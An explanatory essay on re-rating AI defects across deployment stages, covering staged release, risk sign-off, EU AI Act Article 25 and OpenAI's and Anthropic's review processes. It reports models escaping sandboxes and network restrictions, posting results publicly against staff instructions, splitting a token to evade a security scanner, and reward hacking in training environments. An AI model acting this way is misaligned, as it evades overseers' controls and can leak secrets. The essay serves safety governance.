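Staged release works best for fairly common failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited use by staff, it did things that OpenAI's tests had missed. Staff told it to post some results only on the company's Slack. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted the results in a public GitHub repository because the task's instructions said to post them there. Another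 time, it split a login token into fragments to get it past a security scanner.

OpenAI withdrew access, added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, and replayed some of the earlier failures. The new safeguards caught considerably more of them and missed only ones that OpenAI judged low-severity, so it restored limited access. This is good evidence for releasing in stages, although even a small trial can do harm before anyone intervenes. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already read it and used the idea. If the post had contained a password, the damage would have been permanent.

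A trial can also be too small to reveal a defect. If the deletion agent ran 200 commands a day for a week, it would have about a three in four chance of making no mistakes, and the team might conclude that the problem had gone away.

### Signing for the risk that remains

Some risk usually remains, and somebody has to accept it. The US Department of Defense's safety standard requires the appropriate authority to accept a known risk before exposing people or equipment to it. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must also formally agree. This is sensible because the users would suffer the harm and may know things about the setting that the authority doesn't.

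The sign-off should state the acceptable risk as a number. Hawkins and colleagues say safety requirements should specify what risk is acceptable, and suggest the performance of an existing system as one source for the limit. If the company's own administrators used to delete the wrong folder once a month, the agent's 0.08 restorable deletions a day is still more than twice their rate. A manager could reasonably accept that because the agent saves so much work, but should know the comparison before signing.

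According to an update to OpenAI's safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk of a new model and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. A committee of the non-profit's board oversees such decisions and can halt a release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's restructuring, the committee's chair testified that it had twice formally asked for a delay. The committee has evidently used its power, but judging how strict it is would also require knowing how many releases it reviewed.

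### Who has to re-rate

A supplier knows how its component fails, and an integrator, the company that builds the component into a product, knows where it will run, so neither can re-rate a defect alone. In the deletion example, the supplier might know that the model picks the wrong folder once in 5,000 commands, but only the integrator knows that the agent runs 20,000 commands a day, that it can now delete things and that the reviewers are tired. The integrator should do the calculation because it is the first to know when the workload, the agent's permissions or the quality of review changes. The supplier should provide the failure rates and the conditions under which it measured them.

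In practice, integrators often get less than this. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that companies increasingly know little or nothing about how others train or run the AI components they use, and lack a process for quantifying the risks they inherit.

The documentation that AI developers publish with their models gives integrators some of the information they need. OpenAI's separate rates for direct and indirect prompt injection could help an integrator whose agent reads a few trusted files. An integrator whose agent operates a browser all day would learn more from Anthropic's separate rates for coding and graphical interfaces. Both would still have to measure how often the model picks the wrong folder on their own file systems.

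Descriptions of bad behaviour are harder to use than rates. A customer who read Anthropic's system cards before its models' break-ins would have known about the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, but not which deployments made these defects dangerous. Anthropic's advice about high-stakes changes to live systems is more useful in one respect, because it identifies where customers shouldn't rely on the classifier alone.

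### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some integrators legally responsible for the whole system. Under Article 25, a company that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, the party responsible for the system's compliance. For example, an employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then manage the known and foreseeable risks of the new purpose, which in effect includes re-rating the known defects. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and the Act specifically mentions their tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The same duties fall on a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

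The original provider must cooperate with the new provider and give it the necessary information, unless the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider that includes this restriction in its terms can therefore withhold what it knows about the defects. Integrators who read the restriction will at least know that nobody has assessed the system for high-risk use.

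These duties don't apply yet. An amendment has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Since 2 August 2025, a related duty has required developers of new general-purpose models to give integrators documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

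Article 25 depends on a system's purpose, but other changes can also make a defect's rating invalid. Giving a coding agent delete rights, or letting a model pay invoices that it used to summarise, normally wouldn't make the system high-risk under the Act, however much the expected harm increased. A company that re-rated defects only when the law required it would therefore miss both of these changes.

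### Reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers are also their own integrators, because their staff use new models long before customers do. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that a test just before public release comes too late to catch misbehavior during training or internal use.

OpenAI set out its current rules on 18 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. They divide a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each next stage. A Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives more detail on what changes at each step:

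| Stage | Where the model runs | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In a sandbox, with no live internet access during training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Outside the sandbox, with access to the internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | The model's alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | With many more users, some of them hostile | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

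OpenAI reasonably treats the move to staff use as a major change in risk. A model that tests boundaries does little harm in a sealed sandbox, but it could damage the company's own systems once it can reach them. The review at that point checks for such behaviour, partly by replaying records of real coding work. OpenAI says it has held back models that needed more time to meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

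Safety cases are the less settled part of these rules. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, "an aspirational north star". Outsiders therefore can't assume the document behind a review would satisfy an aviation regulator.

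Reviews between stages also can't catch a change within a stage. The intrusion at Hugging Face began during research, when OpenAI combined a persistent model with unsolvable tasks and weakened safeguards.

Anthropic's published rules now require organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the network settings before every evaluation. These organisations should also confirm that each task has a solution, and tell the model what it may not do instead of just stating that it has no internet access. Each measure restores an assumption that failed in the incidents. The rules don't cover customers who use models with the normal safeguards, so Anthropic has in effect tied the rules to the deployment context.

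It took a similar approach to its training environments. In April 2026 it stopped all changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10% for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review before it was used in training again. Some faulty environments still got through because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A developer needs to check the environments in this way and also review the model when its surroundings change, as OpenAI does, because a properly sealed test can still contain a reckless model that will later be used elsewhere.

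### Re-rating only what has changed

If companies had to re-rate every defect whenever anything changed, reusing a component might cost more than building a new one. Suppose the company with the deletion agent has 200 accepted defects and needs half a day to re-rate each. A full review would take 100 working days, and few managers would approve that just to change permissions.

But most of those ratings don't depend on permissions. If each defect has a record of the assumptions behind its rating, an engineer can search the records for mentions of delete rights or the person who used to do the deleting. If the search finds 14 defects, the work takes 7 days.

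To check for assumptions that nobody wrote down, the team could re-rate 20 of the other 186 defects, chosen at random. Even if all 20 ratings were correct, about 25 of the 186 could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. That is little reassurance for ten days' work, and the team would probably do better to spend the time on the defects with the worst recorded harm. A defect with no recorded assumptions has to be treated as changed, which gives engineers a good reason to keep the records.

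New model versions need different treatment because an update can change every error rate at once. The team can keep a test for each accepted defect, run all the tests automatically on the new version, and re-rate only the defects whose error rates exceed their recorded limits. These tests won't find new defects, so the update still needs ordinary testing.

### Monitoring the assumptions after release

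Some assumptions fail without anyone changing the product, as when people began to ask ChatGPT for personal advice. For the deletion agent with restorable deletion, the team might set these limits in advance:

| Assumption | How to measure it | Re-rate if |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the wrong folder in 1 of 5,000 commands | Count the restores | There are more than 40 in a week, when about 28 are normal |
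| It runs 20,000 commands a day | Read the command log | The weekly average passes 25,000 |
| Owners notice 98% of missing folders within 30 days | Ask the owners of a random sample before the storage expires | More than 2% of the wrongly deleted folders are news to their owners |
| Restoring works | Restore a test folder every week | It fails once |

Restorable deletion makes the first measurement easy, because almost every mistake ends in a restore that the system can log. With human confirmation, the log would show only the mistakes that reviewers caught, so the number could fall either because the agent improved or because reviewers became less attentive.

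A company that relies on reviewers can test them as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them a dangerous command that the system will never run. Twenty such tests are enough to tell a good team that catches 95% of mistakes from a tired one that catches 60%. The good team will catch at least 17 of the 20 about 98% of the time, and the tired team will do so less than 2% of the time. Some of the fake commands should target the wrong folder, since a reviewer who notices a command to wipe the whole disk may still miss a subtler mistake.

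The company also needs to decide what happens when a measurement passes its limit, and how quickly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating 3 minutes later, but the agent's work continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI now pauses such work automatically and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The deletion agent would run about 2,000 commands in two and a half hours, so its software should withdraw its delete rights as soon as a limit is passed and let people investigate afterwards.
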